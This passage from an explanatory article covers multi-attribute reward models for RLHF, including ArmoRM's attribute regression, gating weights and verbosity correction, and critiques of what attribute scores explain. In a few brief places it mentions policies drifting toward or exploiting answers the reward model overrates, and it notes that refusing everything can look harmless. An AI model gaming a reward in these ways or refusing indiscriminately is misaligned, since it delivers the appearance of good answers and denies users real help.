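# Multi-attribute reward models: what their scores explain and what their annotations cost

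## From one reward score to several

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which stands in for a human judgement of how good the answer is. Developers of chat assistants use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model, called the policy, writes answers and an algorithm adjusts it so that later answers earn higher rewards. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers and to filter training data.

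Most reward models score an answer with a single number. A multi-attribute reward model first scores it on several qualities that the designers chose in advance, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity, and then combines those scores into the single number that training requires. The separate scores are meant to show people why an answer did well. Critics object that the scores explain less than they seem to, and that the human ratings behind them cost too much.

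### The training pipeline

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described the procedure as a repeatable loop. People compare pairs of summaries of a Reddit post, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then tunes the policy using the reward model's scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to instructions of all kinds, producing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

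About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and training GPT-3 to imitate these answers produced the initial policy. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers for each of a further set of prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking yields comparisons faster than showing two answers at a time. The reward model was a language model with six billion parameters, in which a layer that outputs a single number replaced the layer that predicts the next word. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose data was not used to train them.

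In the last stage, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the initial policy. Without a constraint like this, the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

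### The Bradley–Terry loss

The standard training objective for the reward model takes its name from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on the statistics of paired comparisons. Write *x* for the prompt, *y*₁ for the answer that the annotator preferred, *y*₂ for the other, and *r* for the reward. The loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

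The function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula: every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. They also point out that reward modelling typically compares each answer only once. A sports league can estimate a team's strength from many matches, but a reward model has to predict an answer's score from its text, and therefore from whatever features of the text correlated with annotators' choices.

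Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had preferred the second answer, the loss would have been about 1.17, and training would have pushed the rewards harder in the opposite direction.

Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the difference at 0.8 and the loss at 0.37. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward of 6.2 for a poem and 1.2 for a piece of tax advice therefore need not mean that the poem is better. Pairwise training also leaves the zero point undetermined. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all rewards so that the contractors' sample answers averaged 0.

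### Absolute ratings and pairwise preferences

Data for reward models come in two main formats. A pairwise preference records which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and sometimes by how much. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). An absolute rating scores one answer on a fixed scale. In HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset, annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4.

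A reward model can learn from absolute ratings by regression, which minimises the squared gap between its output and the rating. This objective does fix a level. Take the two answers from the worked example and suppose that an annotator rated them 3 and 2:

| Rewards for the two answers | Bradley–Terry loss | Mean squared error against ratings of 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.4 | 0.37 | 2.90 |
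| 6.2 and 5.4 | 0.37 | 10.90 |
| 2.9 and 2.1 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split the regression error for a group of answers to one prompt into two parts. With *r* for rewards, *h* for ratings, *e* = *r* − *h* for the errors and bars for averages over the group,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j-h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r}-\bar{h})^2$$

The first part concerns differences between answers to the same prompt. The second ties the average reward to the average rating and has no counterpart in the Bradley–Terry loss. A test of whether the second part matters compared reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer ratings with and without it but otherwise matched. Each model selected the 30% of all answers to 1,123 new prompts that it scored highest. At the larger size, the answers selected by the model with the second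 part had human ratings 0.118 points higher on average. The model without it was slightly better at ordering answers within a prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%).

The gain is modest and the models are small, but the gain appeared at both sizes and in every matched pair of training runs. It doesn't help with choosing among answers to a single prompt, because that depends only on the order of their scores, not the level. The level matters when someone compares scores across prompts or, like the users of a multi-attribute model, wants to read "3 out of 4 for correctness" as a statement about the answer itself.

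### What the benchmarks measure

Most tests of reward models, like the Bradley–Terry loss, depend on how the model ranks answers to the same prompt. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one for each prompt, across chat, reasoning and safety, and counts how often the chosen answer gets the higher reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. In most of its six domains the reward model must find the one right answer among four, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model detects small errors of substance when the wrong answer is longer or more neatly formatted.

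RewardBench is now saturated, with the best models scoring above 95% by 2025, and Wang and colleagues judged it no longer relevant for comparing them. They also found that it contains clues unrelated to quality, such as maths problems in which the right and wrong answers mark their final result differently. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had already reported in 2024 that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after the policy had trained on the reward. Scores on RM-Bench have also risen quickly. In 2024 a leading reward model got 46.6% of its hard pairs right, which is below chance, and a year later the best model that Wang and colleagues trained with the Bradley–Terry loss reached 80.0%.

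### What one number leaves out

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The first answer correctly describes it as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored it 4.48. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it false, and scored 4.47. The third repeats the error, adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66, so a reader can't tell from the scores alone which answer is true.

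The same thing can happen when two answers get the same reward. Suppose a short, accurate answer about the cat and a long, inaccurate one both score 2.4, the first because it is accurate and the second because it is long. Training then encourages the policy equally toward both kinds of answer.

Attributes are meant to show why an answer earned its reward. An attribute is a quality that the designers chose in advance and that annotators rated, here correctness and verbosity on a scale from 0 to 4. An attribute score is the reward model's prediction of the rating that an answer would get. Suppose a short answer scores 3.6 for correctness and 1.2 for verbosity, a long one scores 1.2 and 3.6, and the aggregation rule gives each attribute a weight of 0.5. Both rewards are 2.4, but correctness contributed 1.8 to the short answer's reward and only 0.6 to the long one's. Decomposition, which splits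 a reward into the contributions of its attribute scores, would also show the developers that their weights reward verbosity as much as correctness.

Decomposition produces attribute scores but does not explain them. It does not show, for example, why the short answer got 3.6 for correctness. The cause might be the word "superposition", the textbook phrasing, or the absence of hedging. Each of these is a feature, which is a property of the text or a direction in the model's internal activations that influences a score, whether or not anyone has named it. Feature-level attribution shows which features produced a score. The test is to change a feature and check whether the score changes as predicted.

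The cat answers provide a crude test of this kind. Swapping the one word that determines whether the sentence is true changed the reward by 0.01, while adding the extra clause changed it by 0.19. This is a single example, chosen to show a failure, and it concerns the total reward rather than a correctness score. It may still be relevant to multi-attribute models, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list the 3.1 version of the same model among those with separate outputs for rated attributes.

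### Where the several scores came from

Developers had reasons to separate qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness well before they wanted explanations from reward models. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two sets of preferences. Some workers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, as one would expect if refusing everything looks harmless and complying with everything looks helpful. Bai and colleagues found that a single reward model could learn both kinds of preference from a mixture of the two sets, so they kept one score. OpenAI's contractors recorded eleven yes-or-no labels for InstructGPT's outputs,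 including whether an answer made things up, but OpenAI used these labels for evaluation and trained the reward model on the contractors' rankings.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) split the reward into three scores. They argued that an overall preference between two long answers does not show which parts or aspects decided it, so they had annotators mark the text that contained errors and trained three reward models on the marks. The first scored each sub-sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, the second scored each sentence for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. The training reward was a weighted sum of the three scores, and changing the weights produced policies with different strengths.

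HelpSteer followed in November 2023, with ratings on several attributes for every answer. Nvidia built it for SteerLM, a method that puts the desired attribute values into the policy's input during training, so that a user can later ask for, say, high correctness and low verbosity. Such ratings could also train a reward model.

### The two charges

By 2024 researchers were building reward models that rate a response on several attributes. In the usual design, a regression layer on top of a language model predicts the ratings, and a weighted sum of the predictions gives the reward. ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, is one example. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) credit such models with "significant progress" over a single score but make two criticisms of them.

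One limitation is a lack of feature-level interpretability. A correctness score is more informative than a single reward score, but, as the paper puts it, "individual dimensions remain opaque at the feature level". The introduction calls it "not feasible" to trace a decision to interpretable features in these models, while the abstract claims only that the models often fail to provide such attribution. The difference matters because a model that comes without feature-level attribution might still allow it with extra analysis.

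The other criticism is that annotation costs rise substantially, since someone has to rate every answer on every attribute. According to Zhang and colleagues, this makes the method scale badly, complicates the annotators' task, and makes their ratings more subjective and more variable from person to person. If annotators cannot rate correctness and helpfulness consistently, or cannot distinguish between them, a larger budget alone will not fix the scores.

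Zhang and colleagues use both criticisms to introduce a rival design, a reward model that computes its score from the features of a sparse autoencoder and needs only ordinary pairwise preferences. The experiments in the main text test that design. None of them measures what attribute ratings cost or tests whether the attribute scores of existing models can be traced to features. Zhang and colleagues kept both criticisms in the abstract when the paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial-intelligence conference, in March 2026.

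## How attribute scores are learned and combined

ArmoRM, released in May 2024, first learns to predict the attribute ratings and then learns how to combine the predictions into one reward. Because these steps are separate, it is a good model to examine in detail. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a university group separate from the Nvidia team behind HelpSteer, built ArmoRM and describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, where they call attributes "objectives".

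### Predicting the ratings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one, called a hidden state. ArmoRM's language model, its backbone, is Llama-3 8B without the layer that normally predicts the next word. The prompt *x* and the answer *y* go in together, and the hidden state of the last token after the final layer represents the whole text. Call this list *z* and its length *d*. A linear layer turns *z* into *k* attribute scores:

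$$z = f_\theta(x,y), \qquad r = W^\top z$$

Here θ stands for the backbone's parameters, and *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, one column per attribute. Each attribute score is therefore a weighted sum of the same *d* numbers, with different weights for each attribute.

The training objective is again squared error, now summed over the attributes. With *q* for the annotators' ratings of an answer, it is

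$$\min_{\theta,\,W}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W^\top f_\theta(x,y) - q \big\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose an answer has ratings of 0.75 for correctness and 0.50 for verbosity, and the model predicts 0.70 and 0.60. The squared gaps are 0.0025 and 0.01, which add up to an error of 0.0125.

Many developers convert attribute ratings into pairwise preferences before training. Wang and colleagues object that this discards information, because a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had already used regression on several attributes in *HelpSteer*. They added one regression output per attribute to the last hidden state of Llama 2 13B and found that this worked better than the language-model-based predictor in the original version of SteerLM.

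Although the formula allows training to change both θ and *W*, the ArmoRM group kept θ fixed. They ran every example through the backbone once, saved the hidden states, and fitted *W* on a CPU with a standard linear regression routine. This takes little compute, but the attribute scores can use only information that a weighted sum can extract from the existing hidden state. The backbone came from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so pairwise preferences had shaped the hidden states before the group used any attribute ratings.

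### Datasets that rate different attributes

No single dataset rated everything the group wanted, so they merged eight:

| Dataset | Examples | Attributes rated |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | safety |
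| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | one general score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | one score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | instruction following (shared with UltraFeedback) |

ArmoRM's 19 attributes come from datasets with different rating scales. HelpSteer's runs from 0 to 4, UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, and BeaverTails has only true or false. Wang and colleagues converted all of them linearly to a range from 0 to 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. They kept similar attributes separate because different judges had rated them under different guidelines. For example, ArmoRM has one helpfulness score learned from HelpSteer, which people rated, and another from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated.

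Merging leaves most of the table of ratings empty, since a HelpSteer answer has five ratings and no value for the other 14 attributes. The group skipped the gaps when computing the loss. If *O*ₙ is the set of attributes for which example *n* has a rating, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_n \sum_{i \in O_n} (r_{n,i} - q_{n,i})^2$$

Because the backbone is frozen, the columns of *W* share no trainable parameters, so this sum amounts to 19 separate regressions, each fitted only to the datasets that rate its attribute. The safety score depends on 30,000 BeaverTails examples and the correctness score on 35,000 from HelpSteer. ArmoRM outputs all 19 scores for every answer, even when an attribute doesn't apply. A poem, for example, gets a code readability score extrapolated from weights fitted to answers about programming, and the score's label doesn't indicate this.

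Developers who also train the backbone lose this separation, because ratings of one attribute then change the hidden state used to score all the others. The HelpSteer group trained a model this way on nine attributes, five from their own data and four (quality, humour, toxicity and creativity) from Open Assistant, a dataset that volunteers wrote and rated.

### A gating network for the weights

The simplest aggregation rule is a weighted sum with the same weights for every prompt. Wang and colleagues considered this too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and hardly at all when it asks for help with a maths problem. ArmoRM therefore has a gating network, which computes a separate set of weights for each prompt:

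$$g = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}_\phi(f_\theta(x))\big), \qquad g_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i g_i = 1$$

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network, here with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and parameters φ. Its input is the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which the backbone has to compute anyway before it processes the answer. The softmax function makes the outputs positive and scales them to add up to one. The design is named after mixture-of-experts networks, in which a gate weights the outputs of several specialised parts.

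The answer plays no role in setting the weights, so two answers to the same prompt always share them. Ignoring the verbosity correction for the moment, the gap between their rewards is

$$R_A - R_B = \sum_i g_i\,(r_{A,i} - r_{B,i})$$

Each attribute thus accounts for a definite part of the gap between two answers' scores. If the weights also depended on the answer, one answer could score higher because it had changed the weights, and the gap would be harder to explain.

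The gating network learns from pairwise preferences. With the backbone and the regression layer frozen, training adjusts φ and a scaling factor β to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\min_{\phi,\,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big)\right]$$

The scaling factor β matters because the attribute scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, and their weighted sums differ by even less. Without scaling, a gap of 0.06 would give a preference probability of 0.51, even if annotators clearly preferred one response. With β at its starting value of 100, the same gap gives 0.998.

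The preference pairs used to learn ArmoRM's weights come from ten datasets. Nine contain about 974,000 pairs in total, and the tenth is the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Five of the ten also appear in the table of rated datasets, and for some of these, such as HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the pairs were converted from the ratings. Others, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, contain only preferences. ArmoRM therefore needs absolute ratings for the attribute scores and pairwise preferences for the weights, in addition to the preferences used to train its backbone.

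### Correcting for verbosity

Most of the attribute scores turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. A gating network with non-negative weights cannot cancel that, because it can add scores but never subtract one. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust each score before weighting it:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \mathrm{Corr}_{\mathcal{D}}(r_i',\, r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0$$

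Here *r*_verbose is the verbosity score learned from HelpSteer, and 𝒟 is a reference set of answers, in this case UltraFeedback. The reward is then *R* = Σ *gᵢrᵢ′*.

If the correlation is the ordinary Pearson coefficient, a short calculation gives λ. The covariance of *rᵢ* − λ*ᵢr*_verbose with *r*_verbose has to be zero, so

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,\, r_{\text{verbose}})}{\mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})}$$

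Here λ is the slope of a line predicting attribute *i* from verbosity, and subtracting λ times the verbosity score leaves the part of the attribute score that verbosity does not linearly predict. However, the group used Spearman's coefficient, which correlates ranks instead of values and gives no such formula, so λ has to be found by numerical search.

The correction guarantees that the adjusted scores are uncorrelated with verbosity only across the reference set. The scores may still rise or fall with verbosity among answers to a single prompt or in a different collection of answers. The correction also does not distinguish padding from useful detail. HelpSteer defines verbosity as the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for, and its annotators' ratings of verbosity and helpfulness are mildly positively correlated (0.26). When extra detail makes an answer more helpful, the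 subtraction removes credit that the answer deserved.

### What the decomposition shows

For example, a reward model might score answer A 0.80 for helpfulness, 0.60 for safety and 0.90 for verbosity, and score answer B to the same prompt 0.70, 0.90 and 0.40. If the gating network gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9, safety 0.1 and verbosity 0, then without a correction A ranks higher, with a combined score of 0.78 to B's 0.72.

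Now apply the correction to helpfulness only, with λ = 0.3. A's helpfulness falls from 0.80 to 0.53 and B's from 0.70 to 0.58, and B wins by 0.612 to 0.537. Moving the subtracted amounts into a column of their own makes the change easier to follow:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no correction | 0.720 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.780 |
| B, no correction | 0.630 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.720 |
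| A, λ = 0.3 | 0.720 | 0.060 | −0.243 | 0.537 |
| B, λ = 0.3 | 0.630 | 0.090 | −0.108 | 0.612 |

The table shows that A leads on helpfulness by 0.09 and trails on safety by 0.03, and that the verbosity penalty lowers its score by another 0.135 relative to B. It also shows how close the decision was, since any λ above about 0.13 makes B the winner. Even with no penalty, B would win if the weight on helpfulness fell below 0.75, as it might for a riskier prompt. A developer who thinks A is the better answer can therefore check whether λ and the helpfulness weight are set correctly.

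The verbosity column has a counterpart in ArmoRM itself. Expanding the formula for the reward gives

$$R = \sum_i g_i r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

so the final weight on verbosity can be negative even though every output of the gating network is positive. In a blog post accompanying the model's release, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) print part of a real decomposition. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the answer is a bare list of nine words. For HelpSteer's five attributes the human ratings were 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2, and ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3, so it underrated the answer a little on every attribute but kept coherence at the top and complexity and verbosity at the bottom.

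The largest weight, 0.199, falls on code complexity, although the prompt has nothing to do with code. The next largest in magnitude are −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following. One example is weak evidence, but the training objective does not prevent such weights. The Bradley–Terry loss is low for any weights that predict people's choices, whether or not they make sense to a reader. When several scores are correlated, the gating network can also shift weight from one to another with little effect on the loss.

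The attributes include UltraFeedback's overall score and Capybara's overall quality, which both rate the whole answer. If these make up most of a high reward, the decomposition mainly shows that the answer was rated highly overall, without explaining why.

### Fixed weights, prompt-dependent weights and user-set weights

Fixed weights are the easiest to inspect because there is only one set of numbers to read. A developer can also choose them by hand, without any preference data. However, the same weights apply to every prompt, so a safety weight suited to questions about explosives is also used for questions about algebra.

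Prompt-dependent weights avoid that compromise, but they change with each prompt, so no single table describes how the model values its attributes. A developer who wants to know whether such a model favours long answers must examine the weights over a large sample of prompts. Prompt-dependent weights also require pairwise preferences and a second round of training.

A user or developer can also set the weights directly, which Wang and colleagues present as one of the advantages of the design. If a reward rests 40% on helpfulness and 60% on length, someone can reset it to rely on helpfulness alone. Wu and colleagues had already shown with fine-grained reward models that different weights lead to different policies. In the example above, a user who weights helpfulness and safety equally would rank B first, by 0.80 to 0.70. The weights reflect what the user wants, but without preference data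 there is no way to test whether the resulting rewards match the user's actual choices.

SteerLM also gives users control, but they set target attribute values for the policy instead of weights in the reward. The HelpSteer experiments used the top value of 4 for most attributes and 0 for creativity, humour and toxicity. Users can choose intermediate targets, such as a verbosity of 2 for a medium-length answer, whereas with a weighted sum they can only increase verbosity, decrease it or ignore it.

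A decision tree can replace the weighted sum as a way to combine scores. Li (2025) fitted a linear layer on top of a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model to score answers on the five attributes in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, then used a decision tree to compare pairs of answers. The tree applies up to three tests to the differences in score, starting with helpfulness, and each path ends in a probability that people prefer the first answer. This model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, compared with 94.3 for the model that supplied its backbone.

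A tree of three yes-or-no questions is easy to follow, and it can use one attribute only when the two answers' scores on another are close. But it can output at most eight different probabilities, one for each endpoint. Because it compares two answers and doesn't give each its own reward, it is better suited to choosing between answers than to PPO. When Li fitted a tree to human ratings and preferences, helpfulness came first, then correctness and then coherence. Helpfulness is the annotators' overall rating of the answer, so its place at the top explains less than it might appear to.

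### Training preference and attribute outputs together

ArmoRM's attribute ratings never change the backbone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, take the opposite course with a model called SMORM. It has two linear layers, or heads, on the same hidden state. One outputs a single preference score and the other outputs a score for each attribute. Training minimises the sum of their losses:

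$$\min_{\theta,\,w_S,\,W_M}\; -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_S}\Big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top (z_{\text{chosen}} - z_{\text{rejected}})\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_M}\big\lVert W_M^\top z - q \big\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss on a set of pairs, 𝒟_S, and the second is the regression loss on a set of rated answers, 𝒟_M. Both terms depend on θ, so each kind of label influences the hidden state that the other head uses. The two sets need not share any prompts or answers, so someone with many pairs and few ratings can use all of both. This addresses the gaps between datasets differently from ArmoRM, which skips terms.

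Zhang and colleagues arrived at this design after trying two separately trained reward models, one for preferences and one for attributes, and combining their outputs. That doubled the computation, and in one of their tests the weaker attribute model dragged the combination below the preference model alone. In SMORM, one pass through the backbone serves both heads. The name covers three ways of computing the reward:

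- SMORM-F uses only the preference score.
- SMORM-L uses the average of the attribute scores.
- SMORM-M uses the average of the preference score and the attribute scores.

SMORM-L sums the attribute scores with equal weights, so a reader can see how much each attribute contributed to the reward. With HelpSteer2's attributes, this means that a higher verbosity score raises the reward. SMORM-F returns a single number, which doesn't show why an answer scored well, even though attribute ratings helped to train the model.

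A theorem in the paper connects the two heads. Under assumptions that include a positive relation between preferences and average attribute ratings, there are constants *c* and ε such that

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i \;\ge\; c\, r_{\text{pref}} - \varepsilon$$

where *r*_pref is the preference score and *K* is the number of attributes. A high preference score then sets a floor under the average attribute score. It sets none under any particular attribute, so an answer with a high preference score could still have a low score for correctness. And of two answers, the one with the higher preference score has the higher floor but not necessarily the higher average. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well SMORM resists policies that exploit flaws in the reward, and report gains over the models they compared it with.

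### Predicting a distribution of ratings

Squared-error regression predicts the average rating, which can be misleading when ratings are divided. If ten very similar answers receive six safety ratings of 0 and four of 1, the best single prediction is 0.4, a rating that nobody gave. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) replaces each attribute's single output with several that together describe a distribution. Its model, QRM, otherwise resembles ArmoRM, with a frozen backbone, linear layers for the attributes and a gating network.

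Each output predicts a quantile, the value below which a given share τ of the ratings falls. For a rating *q* and a prediction *p*, the loss is

$$\ell_\tau(q,p) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(q-p) & \text{if } q \ge p \\ (1-\tau)\,(p-q) & \text{if } q < p \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.9, predicting one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and predicting one point too high adds 0.1, so training raises the prediction until about 90% of the ratings lie below it. In the safety example, the quantiles at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are 0 and those at 0.7 and 0.9 are 1. These five quantiles still average 0.4, but they also show that the ratings are divided.

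The gating network then combines the attributes one quantile at a time:

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(\tau) = \sum_m g_m\, Q_m(\tau)$$

Dorka trains the gating network with the Bradley–Terry loss on the average of this combined distribution. This average equals the weighted sum of the attributes' averages, so it can be decomposed in the same way as ArmoRM's score. QRM can also run with fixed weights. Averaging quantiles does not produce a mixture distribution in the usual statistical sense, although Dorka calls the result one. If helpfulness is certain to be 1, safety is certain to be 0 and each has a weight of 0.5, every combined quantile is 0.5, whereas a mixture would put half the probability on 0 and half on 1. The final distribution can therefore hide a conflict between attributes that is still visible in their separate distributions.

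The distribution makes it possible to penalise answers that might be very bad. Dorka averages −e^(−*ar*) over the distribution instead of the reward *r* itself, where a larger *a* gives more emphasis to low rewards. With *a* = 2, an answer certain to get a reward of 0.4 scores −0.45. An answer with a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 1 has the same average reward but scores −0.65. A policy trained with this objective produced fewer extremely negative answers than one trained on a single-number reward. The distribution made little difference on RewardBench, where QRM averaged 91.2 over the four main categories and ArmoRM averaged 90.8.

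*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler version, URM, which predicts the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each attribute. This takes only two outputs per attribute, but a normal distribution has one peak, so it cannot represent the divided raters in the safety example. In both models, a wide distribution may mean that people disagree about such answers, or that the hidden state lacks the information needed to predict their ratings.

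### ArmoRM's original result

ArmoRM ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard in May 2024 with an overall score of 89.0. The Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. A 340-billion-parameter Nvidia reward model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 89.3 soon afterwards. RewardBench is now saturated, so these scores are useful mainly for showing what the design achieved at the time.

The gap of 5.4 points is not a measurement of what attributes add, because ArmoRM differs from the earlier model in several ways at once. It has attribute ratings, a correction for verbosity, a gating network and around a million preference pairs to train that network. In the published version of their paper, Wang and colleagues separate out one of these differences. They learned a single fixed set of weights for the same 19 attributes, with the same correction and in the same training set-up:

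| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| ArmoRM, gating network | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

The overall score also includes a group of older test sets at half weight. Combining the attributes with fixed weights gave a score 1.3 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model's, and making the weights depend on the prompt added another 4.1 points. On Chat Hard, which contains the trickier conversational pairs, the fixed-weight version did worse than the model it started from.

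An attribute score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *z*, and a fixed-weight reward is a weighted sum of attribute scores, so the reward is also a weighted sum of the numbers in *z*. A Bradley–Terry model with a single linear output has the same form. One linear layer on the same frozen backbone can therefore produce any ranking of answers that fixed attribute weights can, which helps to explain why the first gain was small. The gating network varies the weighted sum from prompt to prompt, but it could do so whether or not the columns of *W* stood for qualities that people had rated. Isolating the effect of the attributes would require a comparison with a second model that had the same backbone, preference pairs and gating network, but 19 arbitrary directions in place of the rated ones.

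Lou and colleagues trained ordinary attribute outputs, one number per attribute, on HelpSteer2 from two different Bradley–Terry models, and the results depended on the starting model. The RewardBench score rose from 84.4 to 88.3 with FsfairX, the source of ArmoRM's backbone, but fell from 92.5 to 92.0 with Skywork-RM. They point out that Skywork-RM had already used HelpSteer2 in training and FsfairX had not, so part of the gain from FsfairX may come from new data rather than from splitting the reward into attributes. Skywork-RM also started eight points higher, which left it less room to improve.

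## Why an attribute score does not show what caused it

A multi-attribute reward model can show that correctness contributed 0.4 to an answer's reward. That number doesn't show whether the answer got its correctness score by being correct. Zhang, Shi and colleagues were not the first to object to this. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had already noted that splitting a reward into aspects such as correctness and verbosity provides no "upstream explanations" for the aspect scores themselves. Written out in steps, the argument is:

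1. The total reward is a weighted sum of attribute scores, so each attribute's contribution to it is exact.
2. Each attribute score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, and those numbers do not stand for separate, nameable properties of the text.
3. Training picks the weights that best reproduce the annotators' ratings. The attribute's name therefore records what the score was meant to predict, and not which properties of the text it depends on.
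4. Decomposition into attribute scores therefore stops one level above the causes.

### From the reward down to the hidden state

The claim about the total reward holds for ArmoRM and any other model that adds up weighted scores. It doesn't hold for Li's decision tree, which has no sum to split, because the effect of one score difference depends on the path through the tree, which the other score differences help determine.

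Leaving the verbosity correction aside, the formula for an attribute score can go straight into the formula for the reward:

$$R = \sum_i g_i\, r_i = \sum_i g_i \sum_{j=1}^{d} W_{ji}\, z_j$$

ArmoRM's correctness score can itself be split exactly into 4,096 terms, one for each entry in the model's hidden state. These terms don't explain the score to a reader, because nobody knows what a given entry stands for. Most entries are active for any text, and a property such as politeness is usually spread over many entries that also carry other information.

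If a correctness score predicts correctness ratings well, that limits what the score can depend on, but only to the extent that correctness varies separately from other properties in the training answers. If correct answers in the training data also tend to be longer, more confident or better formatted, then weights that use those properties may predict the ratings almost as well as weights that use correctness.

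### Two correctness scores that agree in training

Suppose that two features matter. Content is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Training could produce either of two correctness heads:

$$h_1 = 0.8\,\text{content} + 0.2\,\text{length}, \qquad h_2 = 0.2\,\text{content} + 0.8\,\text{length}$$

If every right answer in the training data is long and every wrong one is short, content equals length throughout and both heads return the same score:

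| Answer | Content | Length | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and right (in training data) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
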